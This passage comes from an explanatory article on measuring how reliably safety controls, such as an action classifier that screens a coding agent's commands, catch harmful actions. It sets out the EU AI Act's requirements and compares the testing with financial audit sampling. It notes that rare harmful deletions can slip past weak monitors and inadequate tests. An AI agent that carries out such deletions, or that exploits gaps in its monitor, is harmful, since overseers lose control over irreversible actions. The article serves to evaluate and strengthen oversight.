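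### What EU law asks for

The EU AI Act has rules on this for high-risk systems. That category depends on a system's intended use and covers areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, so an ordinary coding agent probably falls outside it. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products covered by other EU safety laws.

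The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, says that all of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027. It cites problems including the late preparation of technical standards, which are meant to show companies how to comply.

Three articles bear on missing data:

- Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be acceptable. Providers must test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".
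- Article 10 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to assess whether the data they need are available, sufficient in quantity and suitable. They must also identify gaps that prevent compliance, and work out how to address them.
- The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and tells providers to declare that level in the instructions for use.

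None of the three articles specifies how many cases to test, a maximum miss rate or a level of confidence. A provider could meet the wording of Article 9 by deciding in advance that a control must catch 59 failures out of 59, or perhaps nine out of ten. Article 15 leaves a similar gap because high accuracy doesn't guarantee a low miss rate. The coding company's classifier in the first example was 97.6% accurate but missed 10% of failures. Standards may eventually settle these points. Until then, the record for each control would cover most of what Article 10 requires for test data.

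### What auditors do, and where the comparison fails

Financial auditors have tested controls on samples for decades. Under AS 2315, an auditor first sets a tolerable rate of deviations, which are cases where staff did not follow the control. That rate might be 5% or less if the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more if other tests also support the conclusion. If 60 items contain no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. Two or more deviations may make that risk too high. The zero-miss bound uses the same arithmetic and is 4.9% for 60 cases.

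Some of the auditors' practices would suit the coding company. Auditors must give every item in the period a chance of being selected, so nobody can choose the convenient ones. If they can't test a selected item, for instance because a document is missing, they ordinarily count it as a deviation. The company could likewise count a test case with an incomplete log as a miss. PCAOB also warns that sampling recorded items will not reveal omitted ones. To find unrecorded debts, an auditor might look at later payments instead. Similarly, the company has to look for damage as well as alarms.

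But an auditor's 60 items are occasions when the control should have operated, such as payments that needed a signature. Nearly all of those payments were probably legitimate, so checking for the signature doesn't show whether the manager would have refused a fraudulent one. The action classifier passes that kind of test easily because it runs on every command. If one command in 10,000 is a harmful deletion, a random sample of 60 has only a 0.6% chance of containing one, so a classifier that never blocked anything would almost certainly pass.

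A 5% failure rate also has different consequences in an audit than in a classifier. A payment without a signature may still be correct, so the PCAOB expects a given rate of deviations to produce a lower rate of errors in the accounts. When a classifier misses 5% of harmful deletions, all of those deletions go ahead. Auditors usually draw conclusions about a past period, while the company wants to know how its control will handle next month's model.

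The PCAOB says that risk levels from other fields aren't necessarily relevant to auditing, because an audit combines many related tests and sources of evidence. Likewise, risk levels from auditing may not be relevant to AI controls. An auditor who finds a control weaker than expected can examine more of the accounts directly before signing the opinion. The company can do something similar only for actions that it can still undo.
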